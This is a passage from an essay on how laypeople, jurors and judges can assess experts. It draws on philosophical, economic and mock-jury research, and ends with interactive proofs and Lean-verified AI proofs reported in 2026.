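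Coady also thinks that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people decided. Suppose each doctor's own examination points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and the first two doctors reach the same diagnosis independently. The odds in its favour are then 16 to 1. If the third doctor's examination points the other way, the odds fall only to 4 to 1, so she should still agree with the first two. She should therefore agree whatever she finds, and so should every doctor after her. A hundred doctors may end up endorsing the diagnosis, but the probability that it is right is still 94%, as it was after the first two.

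No doctor in this example has been lazy or servile, and the third has good reason to go along with the others. But the patient can't learn from her agreement what her own examination showed. A patient who wants a useful second opinion should ask for it without mentioning the first.

### Anderson's test for citizens

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is much more optimistic. She argues that people with no more than a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on scientific questions that affect public policy. She says they should assess each speaker's expertise, honesty and responsibility, then check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

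- To judge expertise, citizens can use a ladder with eight rungs. It starts with laypeople and people with a general science degree, and rises through scientists from other fields and those trained in the field to active researchers, researchers whose work others build on, and leaders of the field. The last three rungs deserve much more weight than the others.
- Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked or cherry-picked data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
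- Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review, promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, and repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it.
- To find out whether experts agree, citizens can look for reviews of the research, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies. They should suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then accept it, even if a few scientists dissent.

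Anderson illustrates the point about repetition with someone who denies evolution and says that there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales. The denier repeats that there are none. A layperson can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. But the denier could have made up a reply, such as that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. Anderson says this would have the form of a rational response, though not the content, so the test, which catches people who ignore objections, would miss it.

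She tried out her criteria on climate change in April 2010, starting from Wikipedia. Through its articles she found a survey of the research literature in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of climatologists who were actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming. A petition on the other side had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

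This is good evidence that the method can work, but climate change is an easy case because the consensus is strong and well documented. Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear reports of a consensus. Anderson thinks this is because knowledgeable citizens have failed to provide clear sources. On some questions, there may also be no consensus to report.

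Even in the easy case, many Americans had not reached the conclusion that Anderson's method supports. In 2010, half thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson blames partisan media, political segregation and "cultural cognition", a tendency to judge experts by whether their claims suit one's values. Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman had shown people authors with strong academic credentials who wrote on climate science, and varied the quotes attributed to them. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed that the authors were trustworthy and knowledgeable experts.

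| Values of the person judging | Authors said the risk was high | Authors said the risk was low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were equally strong, but the authors' conclusions changed the ratings by 38 points in one group and 63 in the other. Anderson takes such results to show that people can judge experts but are not disposed to do so. She hopes more discussion between people who disagree will help.

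The philosopher Johnny Brennan is less confident in novices' ability to judge experts. In a 2020 paper, he argues that people who already hold the wrong opinion need Anderson's criteria most but are least likely to apply them correctly, because they may lack the background knowledge and tend to resist correction. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan considers him an outsider to climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that the example is even harder than it looks, since climate science draws on physics. Brennan recommends that novices examine their own reliability as judges as well as the experts' reliability. This is sensible advice, but the people who need it most may also be the least likely to take it.

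### Who pays the expert

Interests seem easier to assess than independence. Goldman thinks that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. An interest can also distort a sincere expert's views.

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

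Suppose that both groups analysed equally good drugs and that the nonprofit-funded conclusions were all correct. Out of 100 drugs, 38 would deserve an unfavourable conclusion, but company-funded analyses would give one to only 5. Before reading any analysis, a reader should therefore think a given drug has a 62% chance of not deserving an unfavourable conclusion. A company-funded analysis without an unfavourable conclusion should raise this to only about 65%, even if all five unfavourable conclusions were deserved. Such an analysis would be almost worthless as evidence for the drug, although most drugs that passed would be fine.

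However, companies may mainly fund analyses of drugs they already expect to do well, in which case their analysts could be honest and still report few bad results. The comparison shows that funding and conclusions are correlated, but not how much of the difference is due to bias.

Disclosure rules are meant to help the public discount advice from people with conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people can do this. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value with advice from others who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they didn't. Participants discounted the disclosed bias too little,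 and their estimates were worse than without disclosure.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning had freed them from the duty to be fair. Either way, disclosure changed the advice it was supposed to help people interpret. A family doctor with a reputation to protect might behave better than strangers giving advice about coins. But if her patients learned that she owned shares in a clinic, they would have the same difficulty as the estimators, because they would know the direction in which her advice might be biased but not the size of the bias.

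Many disputes have interested parties on both sides. Levy cites Alexander Guerrero, who argued in 2017 that it is not unreasonable to think that incentives, financial and otherwise, play similar roles on each side. Many scientists depend on grants for their salaries and compete for prestige. Guerrero also doubts that novices can learn much from who rebuts whom, since a smooth rebuttal may show only rhetorical skill.

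Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because they are harder for outsiders to see. Researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money might all exaggerate how strong their evidence is. Their agreement would then add much less evidence than it seems to, even if they had never spoken to each other, because the shared bias would lead them to the same errors.

Funders can also mislead the public without corrupting the researchers they pay. Levy gives the example of tobacco companies, which funded research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Someone who checked that research for fraud could have found none. To see the problem, they would have needed to know how rare these causes were.

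### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Outsiders can judge engineers by whether their planes fly, but Nguyen argues that some fields offer no similar test. He calls a field "subtle" if outsiders cannot test whether its experts succeed, and "isolated" if it has no links to a field where they can. A field that is both is a "cognitive island". Particle physics is subtle but not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality and art appreciation the most likely islands. Other fields may come close, such as high finance before the mortgage crash. He calls finance in that period a "cognitive swamp".

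Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are useless as advisers, because people who could recognise them would not need them. Nguyen disagrees, arguing that people with partial expertise can use it to find someone better. For example, a student may find on reflection that her supervisor keeps coming up with better arguments than she does. Someone who is usually thoughtful but often misjudges jokes about race can ask a friend whose judgement he has found good on other matters.

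But this requires a reasonably good starting point. Nguyen argues that on a cognitive island, people have to choose advisers with the same abilities they want the advisers to correct. Someone whose moral sense is good enough will pick advisers who improve it. A racist will pick other racists, who will confirm his views and explain them more eloquently than he could. He will then become more confident in those views and choose his next advisers by even worse standards. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber". It can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest, and checking with more advisers makes it worse.

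The Bayesian approach shows how this can happen to a careful person. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a claim and meets an adviser she thinks is equally likely to be good or useless, with the other figures the same as in the client example. If he agrees with her, she should raise her estimate that he is good from 50% to about 61%. If he disagrees, she should lower it to about 32%. Both changes are reasonable given what she believes, and they help her find good advisers if the claim is true but lead her away from them if it is false. The people who judged the climate science authors may have been reasoning partly in this way, not only protecting their values.

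Nguyen also considers whether people could escape by listening to everyone equally. He cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this helped only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

The argument about islands is convincing, but it is unclear how many islands there are. Nguyen allows that perhaps no field is completely cut off. He also accepts that the same trap exists elsewhere, but says that in most empirical fields, visible results and links to other fields give people more chances to notice their mistakes. A listener is therefore in more danger the further the question is from anything she can check.

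### Does it take expertise to apply the criteria?

Levy makes a broader objection, which would apply to climate science and medicine as well as morality. He accepts that people already consider agreement, credentials and interests, and that it is appropriate to do so. But he denies that novices can use them to work out whom to trust when they really don't know. His argument starts from "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field judges a dispute in another.

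1. Experts who trespass are usually unreliable. Someone who understands how viruses evolve, for example, typically isn't competent to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.
2. To choose between rival experts in a lasting dispute, a novice must settle questions that also belong to the experts' field.
3. Novices are even less well equipped than trespassing experts to settle such questions.
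4. So a novice's choice is at least as unreliable as a trespasser's verdict, and someone who knows that she reached a belief in this way has a reason to doubt it.

The argument depends on the second step, which Levy defends by going through the criteria one at a time. To judge expertise by agreement, a novice needs to know whether the experts are independent enough. But scientists rightly depend on each other. Biologists rely on the theory of evolution even if they have no special expertise in it, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. Climate sceptics say the consensus is groupthink. To answer them, a novice would need to know how much deference is healthy in climate science, which may differ from how much is healthy in linguistics.

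Credentials have a similar problem, because both sides of a lasting dispute tend to have impressive ones. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported what Levy calls the "merchants of doubt", people who knowingly spread a false story about science. A novice might notice that dissenters publish little in leading journals, but the dissenters will say that the journals shut them out. Anderson replies that they could then publish their rejected papers along with the referees' comments, and that they haven't produced a substantial body of such papers. That is a fair point, but even if they did, a novice couldn't tell whether the rejections had been unfair.

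Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Some start by trusting well-known universities and scientific academies, others start with different institutions, and each group then trusts whoever those institutions endorse. Both may check credentials and funding with equal care. In his view, climate sceptics usually go wrong because they started from unreliable sources, and checking more carefully would not help them.

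Levy is right that the criteria can't help everyone. In Bayesian terms, a person who thinks the National Academy of Sciences would endorse the claim that humans are causing climate change whether or not it was true should not change her mind when it does. Almost everything Anderson found in her search came from academies, journals and surveys of people who publish in them, so it persuades only readers who already give those sources some credit.

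But the argument shows less about novices in general, because Levy concentrates on disputes that have lasted, which are the ones the criteria have failed to settle. He says himself that disputes tend not to persist when a track record is easy to understand. If checking credentials and agreement settled nine disputes out of ten within a week, people would still be arguing only about the tenth, and the criteria would look useless to anyone who studied only the disputes that remained.

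A criterion that can be faked can also be useful, as long as it favours the right side more often than the wrong one. Levy grants that dissenters may not be able to find as many well-credentialed supporters as the mainstream can. If qualified people are harder to recruit to a false view than to a true one, the number recruited is some evidence, even for a novice who can't measure how independent they are.

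Trust can also start from observation instead of earlier trust. A passenger can see for herself that planes stay up, which gives her reason to trust aeronautical engineers and, in turn, the people they rely on. Goldman and Anderson can defend the criteria where a fairly short chain like this connects the expert to something anyone can observe. Levy's criticism is strongest where the chain is long and each link is disputed, as it is for someone who wants to know how a lockdown affected public health.

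Levy would put more effort into making the signs themselves reliable. When trade grew and buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller's reputation, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed other ways to vouch for quality. He thinks we need something similar for information, so that genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans and reliable news sources reach more people. He admits that whoever ran such a system would be tempted to abuse it.

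## Opposing experts before a lay judge

A patient can't see what a one-sided leaflet leaves out, but a rival of its author could tell her. American courts rely on this idea. Each side can call its own experts and question the other side's, and then a judge or jury who knows less than any of the experts decides. Economists have worked out when such a contest should bring out the truth, and psychologists have used mock jurors to test whether it does.

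### Advice that cannot be verified

In the simplest case, there is one adviser and no way to check what he says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the person he advises and wants a somewhat different decision. They found that he will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a builder inspects a roof and learns how much of it needs replacing, with any area from 0 to 100 square metres equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly the damaged part, while the builder would like to replace 10 square metres more. If the owner believed the builder's exact figures, the builder would add 10 to each. The owner would learn to subtract 10, and the builder would then add more.

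A vaguer report can still be credible. The builder could say only whether the damage is "small" (under 30 square metres) or "large", and the owner could then replace the average for that range, 15 or 65 square metres. If 20 square metres are damaged, the builder wants to replace 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "small". If 40 are damaged, he wants to replace 50, which is closer to 65, so he says "large". He has no reason to lie in either case, but the owner learns much less than the builder knows. If the builder wanted to replace at least 25 square metres too many, the owner could learn nothing from him.

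### Facts that can be verified

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can hide facts but can't fake them, because their claims can be verified. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the adviser's interests and what he could have disclosed may not need a second adviser. For example, a wary buyer who isn't shown a used car's service history will assume the history is bad. Sellers with good histories will therefore show them, which makes the remaining sellers look worse, so those with fairly good histories will show theirs too. In the end, only sellers with the worst histories gain nothing by showing them.

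A naive decision-maker takes what she sees at face value and infers nothing from silence, so a single adviser can easily mislead her. Competition between advisers can protect her.

1. Suppose that two parties know all the relevant facts and can prove any of them, and that she would decide correctly if she saw everything.
2. Suppose that she is about to make a different decision because somebody has withheld something.
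3. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, at least one of them would prefer the correct decision to this one.
4. That party can disclose everything, and she will then decide correctly.
5. So if she is heading for a wrong decision, at least one party has a reason to stop her.

For example, an injured worker sues his employer, and a naive juror starts by thinking that the worker should get $50,000. Of the four relevant documents, two each justify adding $20,000 and two each justify subtracting $10,000, so the correct award is $70,000. If only the worker could present documents, he would show the two that help him and get $90,000. If only the employer could, the worker would get $30,000. When both sides present their documents, the juror arrives at $70,000 without suspecting either side of hiding anything.

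Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also help when the decision-maker wants to advance the parties' welfare, because a bad decision then gives at least one of them a reason to object. In other settings, she needs both competing advisers and sophisticated scepticism. For example, two companies that sell similar painkillers may be willing to expose each other's factory problems, but neither wants to reveal a side effect that both drugs share.

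### When the dispute is about inference

The argument for the naive decision-maker depends on several assumptions.

- She can verify a fact once somebody discloses it.
- Whenever she is heading for a wrong decision, somebody who knows the missing facts would prefer the right one.
- That person can afford to disclose the facts and has time to do so.
- She draws the right conclusion once she has all the facts.

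The last assumption fails when the experts agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them. Revealing a hidden document would not have helped the mock jurors who knew how the two interviews in the confounded memory study differed but did not see why this mattered. An opposing expert could say that the difference ruined the study, and the first expert could answer that it was harmless. Both statements would be esoteric for the jurors, so the first assumption would fail as well.

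This kind of competition can therefore close an information gap, but it can close an ability gap only if the better expert breaks the inference into steps the judge can check. This is also the hope behind debate between AI systems.

### Why pay for one-sided research?

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts, but someone has to find them first. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search more thoroughly than one neutral investigator. The argument applies when a court can't observe how hard people searched and can reward them only according to its decision.

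Suppose evidence for each side turns up half the time if somebody looks for it, and evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other. A neutral investigator gets a bonus if his findings change the court's decision. If he looks for one side's evidence, he has a 50% chance of earning the bonus. If he looks for both sides' evidence and reports everything, his chance is still 50%, because he finds nothing a quarter of the time and finds conflicting evidence another quarter of the time. He does twice the work for the same expected pay. He could improve his chances by hiding one of two conflicting findings, but that would defeat the purpose of hiring someone neutral.

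Suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes his way. An advocate who doesn't search for evidence never gets paid. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time, when he finds something and his opponent does not. If the fee is large enough, both will search, and each will present whatever helps his own side.

This is a good argument against paying neutral investigators by results, but a salaried scientist who cares about the answer might look for both sides' evidence anyway. Competition can also discourage research. Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen showed in 2017 that experts may investigate less when they expect others to investigate, and that a decision-maker can sometimes do better with one biased expert than with several.

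### Sensitivity and scepticism

Psychologists who study juries distinguish two effects that an opposing expert might have on jurors: sensitivity, which means trusting good evidence more than bad, and general scepticism, which means trusting all evidence less. If jurors accept 80% of sound studies and 70% of flawed ones, the gap between the two is 10 percentage points. An expert who reduced these figures to 60% and 50% would make jurors more sceptical, but the gap would still be 10 points. An expert who reduced only their acceptance of flawed studies, to 40%, would make them more sensitive and widen the gap to 40 points.

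Scepticism can still be useful if most of the evidence is bad. If three-quarters of the studies these jurors saw were flawed, the purely sceptical change would raise their accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5%. But if three-quarters were sound, it would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%.

An experiment has to vary both the quality of the original evidence and the presence of an opponent to separate the two effects. Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera did this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Mock jurors read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described a study. Depending on the version, the study was sound, lacked a control group or contained a confound. Some jurors read no reply from the prosecution. Others read testimony from a prosecution expert who either criticised the study's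 methods or did not discuss them.

Jurors gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound and whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed its methods. So hearing an opposing expert did not help jurors tell good research from bad. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera explains that opposing testimony made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, and so doubt both experts. But either side can usually find someone to criticise a study, sound or not, so jurors learn very little from the mere fact that someone has.

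Levett and Kovera got a slightly better result in a 2009 experiment with a sexual harassment case, which Austin (2013) describes in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*. When the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, and thought the expert who presented it was more competent. But this had no effect on their verdicts, or on how likely they thought it was that the plaintiff had faced a hostile workplace.

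A second expert can even undo the benefit of the first. In a 1995 experiment by Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod, which Austin also describes, a single expert on eyewitness memory made jurors pay more attention to whether a witness had seen the crime under good conditions. When another expert contradicted the first, jurors trusted the eyewitness less and paid less attention to those conditions. But in two simulated age discrimination trials, adding a defence expert did not change the damages jurors awarded after hearing the plaintiff's expert.

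The most encouraging result comes from a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera, in which an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive when she used a visual demonstration to take them through the study's flaws and how these undermined its conclusions. This fits the idea that jurors need an inference broken into steps, since an expert who merely says that a study is confounded asks them to take her word for it.

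An opposing expert can also appear to succeed in an experiment that doesn't test sensitivity. In one simulated sexual assault trial, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison. They gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the comparison's limitations, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But because all the jurors heard invalid testimony, the experiment couldn't show whether the same expert would have been just as effective against a sound comparison.

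### Cross-examination

Lawyers can also expose a weak expert through cross-examination, which the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth. It exposes flawed research only if the lawyer notices the flaw and asks about it, and the jurors understand why the answer matters.

Austin gave 95 lawyers a summary of testimony about an intelligence test. When the test was unreliable, meaning its results were not consistent enough, the lawyers rated its quality lower but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem. When the psychologist's expectations might have biased the results, the lawyers did not rate the test lower, though some wrote questions about the bias.

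Jurors may miss the point even when the lawyer asks good questions. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises research by Austin and Kovera, who published a version of it in 2019. In a simulated trial with 192 mock jurors, the expert admitted under questioning that she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes, and that this could have made the test invalid. The questioning did not help jurors judge the quality of the test. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, scientifically informed questions did help students recognise that a study without a control group was worse than one that had one, but this is the flaw jurors are most likely to notice without help.

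Other experiments are hard to interpret because they cross-examined good and bad experts differently. For *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2009), Jessica Salerno and Michelle McCauley played 55 students a civil trial with one good expert and one bad one. Those who heard cross-examination found the bad expert less credible. But the lawyer had asked the bad expert about his methods and the good one about his credibility. Questions about methods might have damaged the good expert too.

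Unfair questions can damage an expert's credibility with jurors. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, a lawyer began by asking a psychological expert a question that attacked her credibility. Jurors then rated her as less credible whether she admitted the accusation, denied it, or never answered because the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not reduce the credibility of the alleged victim. Austin suggests that jurors may have felt able to judge the alleged victim's testimony for themselves, but relied on other signs to judge the expert's.

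Cross-examination may work better when the problem is easy to understand. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science* (Scurich and Thompson, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse were less likely to convict when a forensic expert admitted that his conclusion was subjective, or that he had known irrelevant facts about the case that could have biased him. People don't need scientific training to see why an examiner who already knows whom the police suspect might find a match. But the expert in the 2019 intelligence-test experiment admitted to a rather similar problem without much effect, so it is hard to predict which admissions jurors will take seriously.

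### Experts chosen by the court

A court can avoid choosing between opposing experts by appointing its own. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed US federal judges for a 1993 report, only about a fifth had ever done so. Judges who had appointed an expert said the outcome almost always agreed with that expert's advice. This may mean that the experts were usually right, or that hardly anybody dared to disagree with them. If an appointed expert is wrong, the parties are back to calling their own experts to show it.

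Christopher Robertson, who discusses laypeople's dependence on interested advisers in *Biased Advice* (2011), has proposed a compromise in which an intermediary chooses an expert to review the case without revealing which side asked for the opinion. Robertson and David Yokum tested this in 2012 with 275 mock jurors, who watched a video of a medical malpractice trial. Blinding one side's expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that side.

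The jurors were right to prefer a blinded expert, other things being equal, since he could not have shaped his opinion to please whoever was paying. But a side can withhold an opinion it dislikes. If it could secretly ask for ten blinded opinions and present only the one it liked best, the jury would again see one impressive expert and not know about the other nine.

### Who should screen the experts?

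Courts also try to stop bad science before it reaches the jury. For much of the twentieth century, American federal courts used a rule from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted to present the results of a blood pressure test meant to detect lies. The court refused because scientists in the relevant field did not generally accept the test. Under this rule, a judge had to find out whether experts in the field accepted a method, but did not have to assess it herself. She still had to choose the field, and her choice could decide whether the test was admitted, since lie-detector examiners may accept a test that psychologists reject.

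In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected their experts because the methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test in federal courts, and that judges should decide whether scientific evidence was relevant and reliable. They could consider whether evidence could show the theory to be wrong, its error rate, whether it had been peer reviewed and whether it was generally accepted. If bad science still got through, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof to protect jurors. An amendment to the federal rules in December 2023 emphasised that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standards for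 admission.

In a 2001 survey of state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only 52% thought their education had prepared them to assess expert evidence. Austin reports how many understood each of the criteria.

| Criterion | Judges who understood it |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review | 71% |
| General acceptance | 81% |

Most judges understood only the two criteria that depend on the opinions of other scientists, so a judge who tries to follow *Daubert* may end up doing roughly what *Frye* required. Lawyers' objections don't help judges much, since 95% of lawyers in a 2002 study said they would ask the judge to exclude an opposing expert's study whether or not it was flawed. Training may help, since judges with some scientific training were better than others at distinguishing sound from flawed research.

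Screening can also make jurors less careful. Nicholas Schweitzer and Michael Saks found in 2009 that mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when it was part of a trial than when they saw it elsewhere. They may have assumed that a judge had already checked it. If judges can't tell good research from bad, their approval may still increase jurors' trust in the research, even though it gives them little reason to believe the research is good.

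In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), Scott Brewer argues that people who lose a case are entitled to a decision that rests on good reasons, and that non-experts choosing between rival scientists usually can't provide one. They don't understand the science well enough to judge the testimony, and general rules of reasoning, credentials and demeanour rarely settle a dispute between competent scientists. A jury may still pick the right expert, but Brewer thinks its choice will often be arbitrary. His objection applies equally to a judge deciding which experts the jury may hear.

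Brewer wants jurors to have good reasons for their judgments, not just to tell sound studies from flawed ones better than chance. Jurors who reject a study because they understand that it needed a control group have a good reason, even if they could not have designed the study themselves. But if jurors distrust a sound study only because somebody testified against it, as Levett and Kovera's results suggest they may, the losing side has a fair complaint.

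Brewer proposes that the person who decides the case be trained in both law and the relevant science. This largely accepts the conclusion of the *Charmides* that it takes a doctor to recognise a doctor. The proposal would be difficult to carry out, because a judge trained as a chemist is still a layperson when the next case depends on epidemiology.

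## Answers that can be checked without expertise

A judge doesn't need training in a subject if the answer comes in a form that anyone can check. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve, but checking a completed one only means confirming that the printed numbers are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Similarly, someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would reach the first one, 83, on the 23rd try, but someone told that the answer is 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication to check it.

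People who are bad at sudoku can still easily tell whether a stranger has solved one. A careful checker will accept every right answer and no wrong ones, a discrimination of 100 percentage points, regardless of whether the person who supplied the answer is honest, fluent or well paid. Socrates' argument that only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender doesn't apply to such answers.

Computer scientists expect that for many problems of this kind, finding an answer is inherently much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this. Some of their assumptions about the size of the gap have turned out to be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any method could solve one such problem. The size of the gap doesn't matter to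 the judge, who only needs checking to be easy.

Some claims can't be proved by showing an answer. For example, a filled-in grid can prove that a sudoku has a solution, but not that it has none. Asking questions can help check such claims.

### Questions the judge can mark

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that they are different colours. She holds one in each hand and lets him look. Then she puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He will always be right if he can see a difference, but if he is bluffing, he has to guess and will be right half the time.

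A bluffer therefore survives k rounds with probability 1/2^k, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. She can mark his answers because she knows whether she swapped the balls, even though she can't see what he sees. The test fails if he can predict the swaps or see them in a mirror behind her. Passing also proves slightly less than he claimed, since he could do it by noticing a scratch on one ball.

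Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea in the 1980s as the "interactive proof". A prover with unlimited ability tries to convince a verifier who has limited time but can ask random questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved a theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, which shows that such a verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

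A strong player can beat a weak one from a losing position, so the verifier can't find out whether a position is winning by playing against the prover. Instead, she turns the question into a claim about the total of an enormous sum. At each stage she picks a random number, and the prover has to make a claim about a shorter sum that depends on it. If his first claim was false, his later claims must be false too, apart from a small chance at each stage that the random number lets him make a true one. The last claim is simple enough for her to check herself.

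The theorem covers only questions that can be stated exactly as a computation, so it doesn't help a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Other proof systems let the verifier question two opposing provers, which is the idea behind debate between AI systems.

### Proofs that hardly anyone has read

Mathematicians can make a proof checkable by writing out every step in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in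 another. People who rely on Lean still have to trust the kernel, but it is the same small program for every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

This became very useful in 2026, when AI systems began producing important proofs that few people could follow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. His attempt at a readable version had reached more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

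Specialists now rely on the checker too. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about shapes with flat faces, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. It says that the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration that tried to settle it in 2010. OpenAI released an AI disproof in November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that she believes the result because it has a Lean certificate, though she hasn't read the proof. She works on closely related problems and could no doubt assess parts of the argument, but a reader who knows no geometry could also accept the result because of the certificate.

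Not every AI proof has such a certificate. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them produced from a single prompt. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that this proof came with a Lean version. But *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the release, lists other results for which Lean had checked only some intermediate steps or nothing. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

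Formalising a published proof in Lean can also reveal mistakes in it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalised a theorem behind a well-known result about interactive proofs with several provers. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of code. The formalisation corrected some conditions and error bounds in the published proof.

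### What the checker leaves to experts

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection, contains a version of the Yang–Mills problem. The problem concerns equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and part of it is to prove that the theory they describe exists mathematically. The collection's maintainers warn that a two-dimensional toy model would satisfy their version, although the real problem is four-dimensional. Until September 2026, their version also contained a contradictory assumption, so no theory could have met its definition. Because there were no such theories, Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about all of them.

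OpenAI's models proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and OpenAI announced the result in October 2026. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had a written proof by 9 September but waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. A committee of five physicists, including David Gross, Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe, then assessed the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could check the code against the problem without following the whole argument, but they had to know what "Yang–Mills theory exists" ought to mean.

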